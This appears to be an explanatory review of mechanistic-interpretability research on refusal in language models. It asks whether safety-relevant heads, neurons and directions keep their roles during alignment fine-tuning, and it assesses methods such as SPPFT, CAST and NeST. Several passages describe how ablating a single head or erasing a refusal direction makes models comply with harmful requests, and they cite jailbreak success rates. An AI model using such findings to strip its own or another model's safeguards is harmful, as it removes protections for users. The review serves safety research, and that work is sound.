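# Do the functional roles of network components stay fixed during alignment fine-tuning?

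## Network components, their roles and alignment fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Developers first set these weights by training the model to predict ordinary text, then adjust them through alignment fine-tuning, which is further training to make the model's answers helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, have traced some behaviours to particular parts of a model, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs).

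Some alignment methods start by measuring which network components matter for a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning then freezes those components, trains only those components, or penalises changes to them. Because fine-tuning changes the network's weights after the measurement, these methods work as intended only if the components keep the roles they had when they were measured.

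### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block, or MLP. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps, leaving out normalisation, roughly like this:

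x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole layer down to one neuron. An experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and then run the rest of the computation.

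An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Each head moves information between token positions, and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) splits this work into two parts. One pair of weight matrices sets how much attention each earlier token gets. Another pair determines what the head copies from those tokens into the residual stream. A head that contributes to refusals might put most of its attention on the word "explosive" and write a vector that later layers turn into "I can't help with that".

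The MLP block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the residual stream and adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by that number. A direction, a different kind of component, is a line through activation space along which activation vectors vary with some property. It is not stored in any single set of weights, and many heads and neurons can write along the same direction.

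Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, examined how three small open models turn the detection of a sensitive request into a refusal. Frank suspected that head 7 of layer 13 in Phi-4-mini was a "gate", an upstream trigger whose signal later heads amplify.

### From pretraining to an aligned model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but trains on example conversations, including polite refusals of harmful requests.

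Developers then usually train on preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] )

where π is the probability of an answer under the current model, π₀ its probability under a frozen copy from the start of this stage, σ the logistic function and β a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the copy. Lowering the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Deployed models go through several rounds of fine-tuning, as Arditi and colleagues note, so "before fine-tuning" can mean the base model or a checkpoint that already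 refuses quite well. A search for refusal heads has much more to find in the second case.

Alignment fine-tuning can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional route to refusal as DPO or RL from human feedback, which changes most parameters. The common, less resource-intensive option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An attention head can still change while its original weights are frozen, because a head with an adapter computes with W + BA, and a head without one receives inputs from layers that have one.

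### Measuring what a component does

The bluntest test of the suspicion about the Phi head is ablation, which means disabling the head and comparing the model's answers with and without it. An experimenter can set the head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Only the head differs between the two runs, so any difference in the answers is caused by the intervention. Frank had people label 33 answers to safety prompts in each condition. The intact model refused all 33 times and the model without the head refused 32 times. With so few answers, this result is consistent with no effect or a modest one (the 95% interval runs from 15 percentage points fewer refusals to 8 more). Disabling ten heads spread across layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33.

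Ablating a single head has had much larger effects elsewhere. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) scored each head of Llama-2-7b-chat by how far its ablation shifted the model's output probabilities on a given harmful query. Ablating the top-scoring head raised the share of harmful queries that the model answered from 0.04 to 0.64. However, replacing a head's output with zeros or random noise gives later layers values they don't normally receive. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that this can push the model away from its natural activations, so that some of the damage comes from the unusual input and not from the loss of the head.

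Activation patching avoids much of this by replacing the head's output with its output on another real prompt. For example, an experimenter can run the model on the harmless prompt "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?", save the head's output, and paste it into a run on the harmful prompt "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?". If the refusal weakens, the head's original output was necessary to maintain it. The experimenter can also paste the output from the harmful run into the harmless one, and if the model starts to refuse, that output was sufficient. Both tests are causal, but they can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with logic gates. With two heads, removing one at a time makes each look unnecessary if either is enough to produce the refusal, and pasting in one at a time makes each look insufficient if the model needs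 both.

Frank ran both tests on the Phi head. The score was the gap in how improbable the ordinary, compliant continuation is after the sensitive prompt and after its harmless counterpart. Patching the head one way closed 3.37% of that gap, and patching it the other way had an effect of 3.31%. Both effects are small, but no other tested head had a stronger combination of the two.

Patching needs a separate run for each component. Qwen3-8B, another of Frank's models, has 1,152 heads, and counting neurons makes the bill far worse. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Write a for the head's output in the current run, a′ for the output one would paste in, and m for the score of interest, such as the logit of a refusal word minus that of a compliant one. Then

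effect on m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

which is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion: the size of the swap times how steeply the score responds to a small change. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, put the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for every component at once. The formula treats the response as a straight line between a and a′, so it goes wrong where the response bends. It is therefore an estimate of a causal effect, good for drawing up a shortlist that real patching can then check. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, did such a check on a version that scores the connections between components. Across four models and three language tasks, patching the high-scoring connections hurt performance substantially more than patching the same number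 of random ones.

Researchers usually find directions by taking a difference in means. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a refusal direction r, but this shows only a correlation. Harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and wording, so in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts in which a minimal edit removes the reason to refuse. To test whether r affects refusal causally, Arditi and colleagues replaced every residual vector x by x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This removes the component of x along r, and refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. Adding r instead made the models refuse harmless requests, including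 one for the benefits of yoga. These results held across 13 models.

A probe is a classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read a property from the activations. It also yields a direction, fitted to separate the two classes as well as possible, whereas the difference in means uses only their centres. On its own, a probe gives correlational evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Probe accuracy also needs a control. Frank's probes for politically sensitive content could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probes dropped to chance only when Frank tested on a category of topics absent from the training set, where the real probes stayed at 91–100%.

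A direction can predict a model's behaviour without having a detectable effect on it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one direction did so with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, just above the threshold they had set in advance. Erasing it had no detectable effect on the model's behaviour. In a Qwen model of similar size, the score was 0.78, and erasing the direction removed about a quarter of the reversals.

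Correlational screens also miss components that matter. When heads in Qwen3-8B were ranked by how much each contributes directly to refusal words in the output, the suspected gate came 292nd of 1,152 on Frank's larger set of prompts. Yet it had the strongest joint result among the ten heads that Frank patched, and disabling it reduced the contributions of five of six later heads.

### Why a role is not a property of the part

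A component's role can depend on the prompt, so even good causal evidence doesn't justify simply calling it a refusal head. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is evidence only about the prompts tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Erasing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the time on sets unrelated to safety.

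The effect of ablating a component also depends on the rest of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda observed the same for single heads on ordinary text. In their worked example, a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model compensate for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. An ablation score therefore reflects both the head's contribution and how much other components compensate for its loss. This compensation may partly explain why disabling the Phi head alone changed so little, although the result would be the same if the head had only a small share in a computation spread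 across many components.

Redundancy also means that a list of important components can depend on the method used to find them. Eswar and colleagues used two attribution methods to pick rows of weights whose removal makes a model refuse. The methods chose largely different rows, yet both removals had this effect. The researchers conclude that such a list is one sufficient set among many, and do not claim that any row on it is necessary. The type of intervention also affects the list. Zhou and colleagues ablated attention heads in two ways, by making a head's attention average over all earlier tokens and by shrinking its output almost to nothing. The two lists of the ten most important heads barely overlapped.

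All this fits into one expression. For a component c,

role of c = average over prompts x in D of [ m(x; θ) − m(x; θ with c replaced) ]

where D is a set of prompts, m a score for the behaviour and θ all the weights of the model, of which only a tiny share belongs to c. Change the prompts, the score or the replacement, and the number changes. It also changes with θ.

### A measurement at one point, a method that acts along a path

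Fine-tuning updates a network's weights hundreds or thousands of times, producing a sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The initial measurement gives each component's role at θ₀, but a method that relies on it acts at all the later points without measuring the roles again. A component's role may change even if its weights are frozen. If a developer freezes the Phi head and trains everything else, the head still applies the same matrices, but earlier layers now feed it different vectors, and later heads may respond differently to what it writes.

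Chen and colleagues raise this difficulty most strongly for skills the model does not yet have. Before training there is no mechanism to find, so a search for the important neurons returns misleading ones, and a method that trains only those may freeze the weights that the new skill needs. Much alignment fine-tuning is a milder case, since it often strengthens or redirects behaviour that an earlier stage put in place, so measurements made before fine-tuning are more likely to hold. How likely has to be tested, and the amount a layer changes is a poor guide. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their four models, the layers that changed most were not the ones that held most of the causally important components. Researchers have to compare the roles themselves before and after fine-tuning, and must first decide whether "the same role" means the same weights, the same direction,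 the same effect on behaviour, or something else.

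## Five meanings of "the role stayed fixed"

Researchers who report that a component kept its role during fine-tuning can mean at least five different things. The example here is the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, where θ₀ is the weights at the initial measurement and θₜ is the weights at a later point.

1. The information is still decodable. A new probe, fitted to the activations at θₜ, separates the two kinds of request as accurately on unseen prompts as a probe fitted at θ₀ did.
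2. The same direction carries it. Requests still separate along the direction found at θ₀, and its cosine similarity with the direction found afresh at θₜ is close to 1. The angle between the two directions is the rotation.
3. The same units rank highest. Score every head or neuron at both points and list the top k each time. Nearly all of the first list is also on the second.
4. Intervening on the same component has the same effect. Ablating or patching it changes the behaviour by as much at θₜ as at θ₀, with the same prompts, score and type of replacement.
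5. The weights are unchanged. This is exactly true only of frozen weights. For the rest, one can say only how far they moved.

Evidence can support one of these meanings and contradict another. For example, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found that in a small Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, new probes could still separate maths problems from factual questions almost perfectly, although the direction separating them had rotated a long way.

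### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how this happens. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

y = v · Wx

Let x₁ be positive for a harmful request and negative for a harmless one, and let x₂ be an unrelated property, such as how much longer the request is than average. W starts as the identity matrix and v starts as (1, 0), so unit 1 holds x₁, unit 2 holds x₂, and the output is x₁.

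Now rotate the hidden units by an angle φ. Let R be the matrix with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ), and replace W by RW and v by Rv. The output becomes

(Rv) · (RWx) = v · RᵀRWx = v · Wx

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The network computes the same function at every angle.

At 30 degrees, v has become (0.87, 0.5). For the input (1, 0), unit 1 holds 0.87 and unit 2 holds 0.5, so they contribute about 0.75 and 0.25 to the output, which is still 1. But reading the hidden units with the old v now gives 0.87x₁ − 0.5x₂. The old readout scales the signal x₁ by cos φ and mixes in some of the unrelated property x₂. At 90 degrees, x₁ is entirely in unit 2, and the old readout gives −x₂, which contains no signal.

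| For the input (1, 0) | 0° | 30° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a refitted probe for x₁ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the signal in the old readout | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Drop in output with unit 1 set to zero | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Drop in output with unit 2 set to zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Drop in output with both set to zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 90 degrees the information is perfectly decodable, but the direction, the top-ranked unit, the effect of ablating unit 1 and the weights have all changed. A method that penalised movement along the old direction would by then be protecting information about the length of the request. At 30 degrees unit 1 still ranks first, but the direction has moved and ablating the unit has a quarter less effect.

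It is just as easy to produce the opposite failure, in which a unit loses its effect on the output but the other measures don't change. If we restore the original W and set v to (0, 1), the output is x₂. A probe still finds x₁ perfectly along the same direction, unit 1 still responds to x₁ more than unit 2 does, and unit 1's incoming weights are unchanged. But disabling unit 1 now has no effect, because the output no longer depends on it. Anyone relying on probes, directions or neuron responses would conclude that unit 1 had kept its role.

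### Which claims follow from which

Most of the five claims don't imply any of the others. If no weight in the network changes, the other four claims hold because the network is the same. Unchanged weights in one component guarantee much less, because its inputs can change. For example, if an earlier layer starts to deliver x₁ and x₂ in the opposite order, unit 1 holds the length of the request, even with the same weights.

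If requests still separate along the old direction, the information is decodable, because a probe could use that direction. A high cosine similarity alone doesn't establish that they separate, because the difference between two averages has a direction even when the two groups overlap almost completely.

If every component keeps its effect, their ranking by effect also stays the same. But a single component can keep its effect and still drop in rank, because others can overtake it. An effect can also stay the same because underlying changes offset each other. If later parts of the model compensate for a missing head, fine-tuning could shrink the head's contribution and the compensation by the same amount, and ablating the head would have the same effect as before.

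Whether the same units rank highest also depends on the score used to rank them. Some methods rank heads by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, and Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that this ranking can change even when the network's function does not. A head's attention depends on the product of its query and key matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c therefore leaves the head's attention unchanged, but it divides the query matrix's gradient by c and multiplies the key matrix's gradient by c. Kim proves that, as long as none of these gradients is zero, choosing a suitable c for each head can put the heads in any order.

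The effect is large in trained models. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, a median of one of the top three heads remained in the top three after such a rescaling. In the most extreme pruning test, the two rankings disagreed on only four of the 22 heads to remove, but one pruned model scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%. Ablation avoids the problem because it measures the output, and attribution patching does because it multiplies the gradient by a change in activation, which cancels the scale. Overlap between two lists made from raw gradients is therefore much weaker evidence about roles.

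### Where a transformer can rotate

The two-unit network has no nonlinearity, which is why it can rotate freely. In a transformer, the residual stream has the same freedom. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this and used it to compress models. Let Q be any rotation matrix and turn every residual vector x into Qx. Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ, and each matrix that writes to it becomes QW. Then

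(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

so the attention heads and MLP neurons receive exactly the numbers they received before. Their outputs enter the stream already rotated, and the final matrix undoes the rotation.

The normalisation steps between blocks are the one complication. RMSNorm, which most recent models use, divides a vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change, but it usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that while these gains stay separate, the only rotations generally available are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Folding the gains into the neighbouring matrices makes all rotations available again. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream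 Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices as well.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a 200-million-parameter model. The model's test loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the change was tiny, much smaller than the differences between models trained from different random starting points.

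A basis is privileged when something about the network makes its individual axes special. Almost nothing in the architecture favours a particular basis for the residual stream, but in trained models it has a partly privileged one. Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in a few dozen coordinates per layer. In a randomly chosen basis, those values would have been spread out. They suspected the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained a small model with plain gradient descent instead, and the effect disappeared.

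The preference for these axes is real but weak. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched single residual coordinates between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. It was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs, but the best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than either. Single coordinates therefore carry some meaning, but for most properties it is better to track a direction across many coordinates.

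MLP neurons are different because each one applies its nonlinearity separately. Suppose the hidden units of the two-unit network have a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values (0, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. After a 90-degree rotation, the same input gives (−1, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the lost value.

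*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) works out exactly which changes to a layer later weights can undo. With no nonlinearity, later weights can undo any invertible change. With a ReLU, they can undo only a reordering of the neurons and a positive rescaling of each, and with a sigmoid, only a reordering. The researchers tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling did.

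The axes of an MLP's hidden layer are therefore privileged by construction, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron does. The numbering of the neurons is still arbitrary. If neurons 17 and 203 swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays the same, but an earlier list of important neurons that included only one of them is now wrong about both.

### Why fine-tuning rarely reshuffles a whole network

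A network's weights could be rearranged in these ways without changing its output, but fine-tuning is unlikely to do this because it starts from the old weights and moves them in small steps. In the two-unit network, the loss is the same at every angle, so the gradient has no component in the direction of rotation, although noise and Adam's separate scaling of each weight can still cause some drift.

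Publicly released models show the same pattern. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) paired each MLP neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in another, then checked whether the pairs followed the original numbering. For Llama 2 and its fine-tuned descendants, they did so closely enough that the probability of it happening by chance was too small for a 64-bit number to represent. One descendant had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The match between Llama 2 and independently trained models was no better than chance.

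Sweeney found the same for residual coordinates. In fine-tuned descendants of Qwen2.5 and related models, 96.2% to 100% of coordinates kept their original positions. Between models from separate pretraining runs, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable match.

So we should expect by default that neuron 17 is still recognisable as neuron 17 after fine-tuning, but this is far from showing that its role is the same. Zhu and colleagues tested whether each neuron resembles its earlier version more than it resembles other neurons, and a neuron can pass that test while its effect on refusals doubles or vanishes. A direction can also rotate while every coordinate keeps its place, if the distinction comes to depend more on some coordinates and less on others. Exact rotations show how many of the five claims can fail while others hold, even when behaviour doesn't change at all. Fine-tuning is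 meant to change behaviour, so it can make some claims fail and others hold in additional ways.

### Layers, heads and neurons

The bottom row of the table shows that setting both hidden units to zero removes the whole output at every angle. The layer therefore keeps its role even though that role moves from one unit to the other. A method that only needs to know which layer matters would still work after the rotation, unlike one that relies on a list of neurons.

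Larger components aren't always more stable than smaller ones. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 keeps contributing 1 to the output, while unit 2, which had contributed nothing, starts contributing −0.5. Unit 1's effect is unchanged, but the layer's effect has halved. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) summarises a similar result from Yao and colleagues, who studied how models learn subject-verb agreement. The heads involved kept changing after accuracy had settled, while a few dozen neurons largely persisted. In another study that Wilam reviews, the set of components in a circuit settled early, but the strength of the connections between them kept changing.

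An attention head is a natural unit for such comparisons, because what it writes to the residual stream doesn't depend on how its internal dimensions are arranged. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the vectors a head copies can rotate freely inside it, as long as its output matrix rotates to match. The query and key vectors, which determine where the head attends, have less freedom in models that rotate them to encode word position. "Dimension 12 of head 7" may therefore mean little even when "head 7" has a definite meaning. Whole heads can also swap places within a layer, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes, because the layer adds their outputs together.

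A refusal direction could also stay fixed while fine-tuning changed which heads write along it. Researchers could then correctly report either stability or change, depending on whether they tracked the direction or the heads.

### The noise floor

Measurements of roles vary somewhat even when the model does not change. The noise floor is the disagreement between two measurements of an unchanged model, and a measured change must exceed it to count as evidence.

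In a study of pretraining, Wilam ranked 147,456 neurons by their response to a piece of Python grammar and kept the top 5%, or 7,373 neurons. Wilam did this twice on the same checkpoint, using two sets of prompts drawn from one design, and the two lists overlapped by 84%. About 1,180 neurons dropped off the list even though the model had not changed.

Suppose the list made after fine-tuning overlaps with the original by 80%. Reported alone, this sounds as if a fifth of the important neurons had lost their role. But 16 of those 20 percentage points are what a repeat measurement would produce anyway. The other four amount to roughly 295 neurons, and it would take several repeat measurements to tell whether even that is more than the usual scatter. Two random lists of this size would overlap by 5%, so the realistic range runs from 5% to 84%, and an overlap of 80% is

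(0.80 − 0.05) / (0.84 − 0.05) = 0.95

or 95% of the way up. An overlap of 40% would be only 44% of the way up, and clear evidence of change.

The repeat measurement has to vary whatever the real comparison varies. Wilam's two prompt sets shared underlying code structures but differed in the surrounding details, so the 84% reflects only the variation those details cause. A comparison that also used new structures would need a higher noise floor.

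Directions need the same treatment. Suppose the true difference between the harmful and harmless averages has length s, and the activations vary around those averages with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. With n prompts of each kind, two independent estimates of the direction in an unchanged model will have a cosine similarity of about

s² / (s² + 2σ²d/n)

With d = 4,096, n = 128, σ = 1 and s = 16, the expected cosine is 256/320, or 0.8, which looks like a rotation of 37 degrees. Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning removes much of this noise, but the result may hold only for those prompts. Using more prompts also reduces the noise, and with 1,024 of each kind the expected cosine is 0.97.

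For interventions, the noise often comes from counting too few answers. With 33 answers per condition, Frank's 95% interval for the Phi head was 23 percentage points wide. If fine-tuning had doubled or eliminated an effect of five points, a second test of that size would probably have missed the change.

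## Alignment methods that rely on roles measured before training

Alignment methods that freeze or train selected components share an argument:

1. The initial measurement finds the components that matter for a behaviour.
2. Those components keep their roles while training changes the model.
3. Therefore, freezing them protects the behaviour, or training them improves it.

The conclusion also depends on the rest of the model not overriding the chosen components. Even if a developer froze every head that contributes to refusals, later layers could still learn during training to ignore those heads' outputs.

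Developers have applied this argument to layers, heads, neurons and directions. ProCon and DiRL anchor directions during training. The methods differ in what has to stay fixed.

### Freezing the middle layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of a model that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The researchers located these layers by comparing the vectors that different requests produce at each layer. In the early layers, the vectors for a malicious and a normal request are about as similar as those for two normal requests, but from a certain layer on they become less similar. The researchers then refined the boundaries of the set by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how many harmless requests the model refused.

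Their method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes these layers while a developer fine-tunes the rest of the model for a new task. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports that the frozen layers are 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B and 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B. That is about a quarter of each model's 32 layers. In its creators' own tests, SPPFT preserved much more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did.

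SPPFT freezes the weights of these layers. This protects refusals only if the layers keep their effect on behaviour while the layers below and above them train.

*SLDR* (2026) points out that methods of this kind find layers that matter for safety without establishing the direction of their effect. Its own measure separates layers that increase refusals when strengthened from layers that decrease them. This distinction matters less for SPPFT, which leaves both kinds unchanged, than for a method that strengthens every layer it identifies.

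### Freezing critical units and training redundant ones

According to the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, safety training mostly teaches a model to choose between answering a request and refusing it, and gives it some standard ways to refuse. If training teaches the model so little, a small part of the network might be enough to store what it learns.

The paper that proposed the hypothesis sorts a model's units by how much safety and general ability depend on each one. Some units matter mainly for safety, some mainly for ability, some for both, and some, called redundant, for neither. Freezing about 7.5% of the units as safety-critical while fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task helped the model retain its safety better. When a model was first being aligned, training only redundant units, about 20% of the total, taught it to refuse with less damage to its other abilities.

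Like SPPFT, freezing critical units works only if the frozen parts keep their effect on refusals. Because it freezes smaller parts than SPPFT does, it leaves more of the model free to learn the new task, but most units in every layer that feeds a frozen unit are still changing.

Training redundant units works only if the other units keep their effects while the redundant ones start writing new vectors into the residual stream. The reason a unit looked redundant also matters. Removing it may change little because nothing depends on it, or because other components compensate, as McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda observed. If other components compensate, the unit could be a backup for some other function, and retraining it would remove the backup without any immediate sign of damage.

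### Skipping heads where safety and ability conflict

Safety training often reduces a model's general ability. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspected that changes to a small group of attention heads cause most of this loss. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), gives every head a conflict score before training, then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores.

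The score has two parts. For each head, the researchers compute the gradient for making refusals of harmful prompts more likely and the gradient for making correct answers to general questions more likely. With cos for the cosine between the two gradients,

O = (1 − cos) / 2

which is 0 if both gradients point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers also disable the head and record how much the model's accuracy on general questions and its safety on harmful prompts change. They convert each change into a percentile rank among all heads, written g for general accuracy and s for safety, and compute

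S = exp(g − s)

The conflict score is C = O · S. A head with perpendicular gradients has an O of 0.5. If it ranks at 0.9 for general accuracy and 0.2 for safety, S is about 2 and C is about 1. If the ranks are swapped, C is about 0.25, and CAST is much more likely to train the head.

The score avoids the rescaling problem that Kim found in rankings based on gradient size. In the main experiments, Cai and colleagues used only a head's query matrix. Rescaling that matrix changes the length of both gradients by the same factor, so the angle between them stays the same. However, S uses the absolute size of the change in safety, so a head whose removal makes the model refuse more can get the same rank as one whose removal makes it refuse less. *SLDR* identifies the same gap in layer-based methods.

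The researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples, changing only the choice of heads. Each cell below gives average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, then the average share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
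| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

The conflict score is clearly informative, since training the lowest-conflict heads preserved 5 to 18 points more ability than training the highest-conflict ones in every model. But most of the improvement over training all heads comes from training fewer of them. On Llama, training a random quarter of the heads recovered 21 points of ability, and choosing the quarter by conflict score added 3.5 more. On Qwen and Mistral, CAST was also 7 to 8 points less safe than training all heads.

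CAST assumes that the ranking of heads stays roughly the same during training, though individual scores can change. Cai and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation because high-conflict regions might shift during extensive fine-tuning. Their training run was short, with one pass through the data in batches of eight, or 1,250 updates. Scores from before training did predict how much ability the model would lose per point of safety gained when each quarter of the heads was trained. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but each was based on only four points.

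The same experiments also tested PCGrad, which doesn't rely on the ranking staying accurate because it computes the safety and ability gradients throughout training and removes the part of an update where they oppose each other. Applied to all heads, it scored 59.7 for ability and 89.8 for safety on Llama, below CAST on both. On Qwen and Mistral, it preserved more ability than CAST but improved safety less. Measuring the conflict once therefore worked about as well as measuring it continually, at least over 1,250 updates.

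The ranking also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Cai and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough for a usable map, but the pattern of conflict differed between task domains. So a developer who computes the map on general-knowledge questions may protect the wrong heads for programming.

### Training safety neurons

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) train only the safety components and freeze everything else. They first run harmful and benign prompts through the model and record each MLP neuron's strongest activation on each prompt. For each layer, they train a probe to separate the two kinds of prompt using these activations. A neuron counts as a safety component if its probe weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

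The method then groups neurons that respond to similar prompts. For each group, it trains one vector, which it adds to the incoming weights of every neuron in the group. The training data consists of harmful prompts paired with refusals and ordinary questions paired with helpful answers.

Across ten text models, NeST reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) from 44.5% to 1.1%, while training an average of 0.4 million parameters. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 1.0% but trained 7.6 billion parameters on average. A LoRA adapter with 4.1 million parameters reduced it to 7.6%. NeST also lowered average accuracy on tests of general ability, by about one point on school maths problems and by four to five points on two tests of knowledge and science.

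The results show that training these neurons is an efficient way to teach refusals. They are weaker evidence that the neurons produced refusals before training, because a probe finds neurons that respond to harmful prompts even if those responses don't affect whether the model refuses. There was also no sharp line between safety neurons and the rest. When Behrouzi and colleagues lowered the threshold from three standard deviations to two, which added neurons with weaker scores, the success rate of jailbreaks fell further, to 0.5%. Raising the threshold to four instead increased the rate to 3.7%.

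In its basic form, NeST doesn't need the safety neurons to stay as they were, since training is meant to change them. It relies much more on persistence when developers reuse a model's list of safety neurons on fine-tuned variants of that model. Behrouzi and colleagues tested this on ten variants of their models, built for purposes such as medical consultation, Korean and programming. Jailbreaks succeeded against these variants 53.8% of the time on average. The researchers reused the list and groups from each original model instead of searching for safety neurons again, and training those neurons on safety data reduced the rate to 0.8%.

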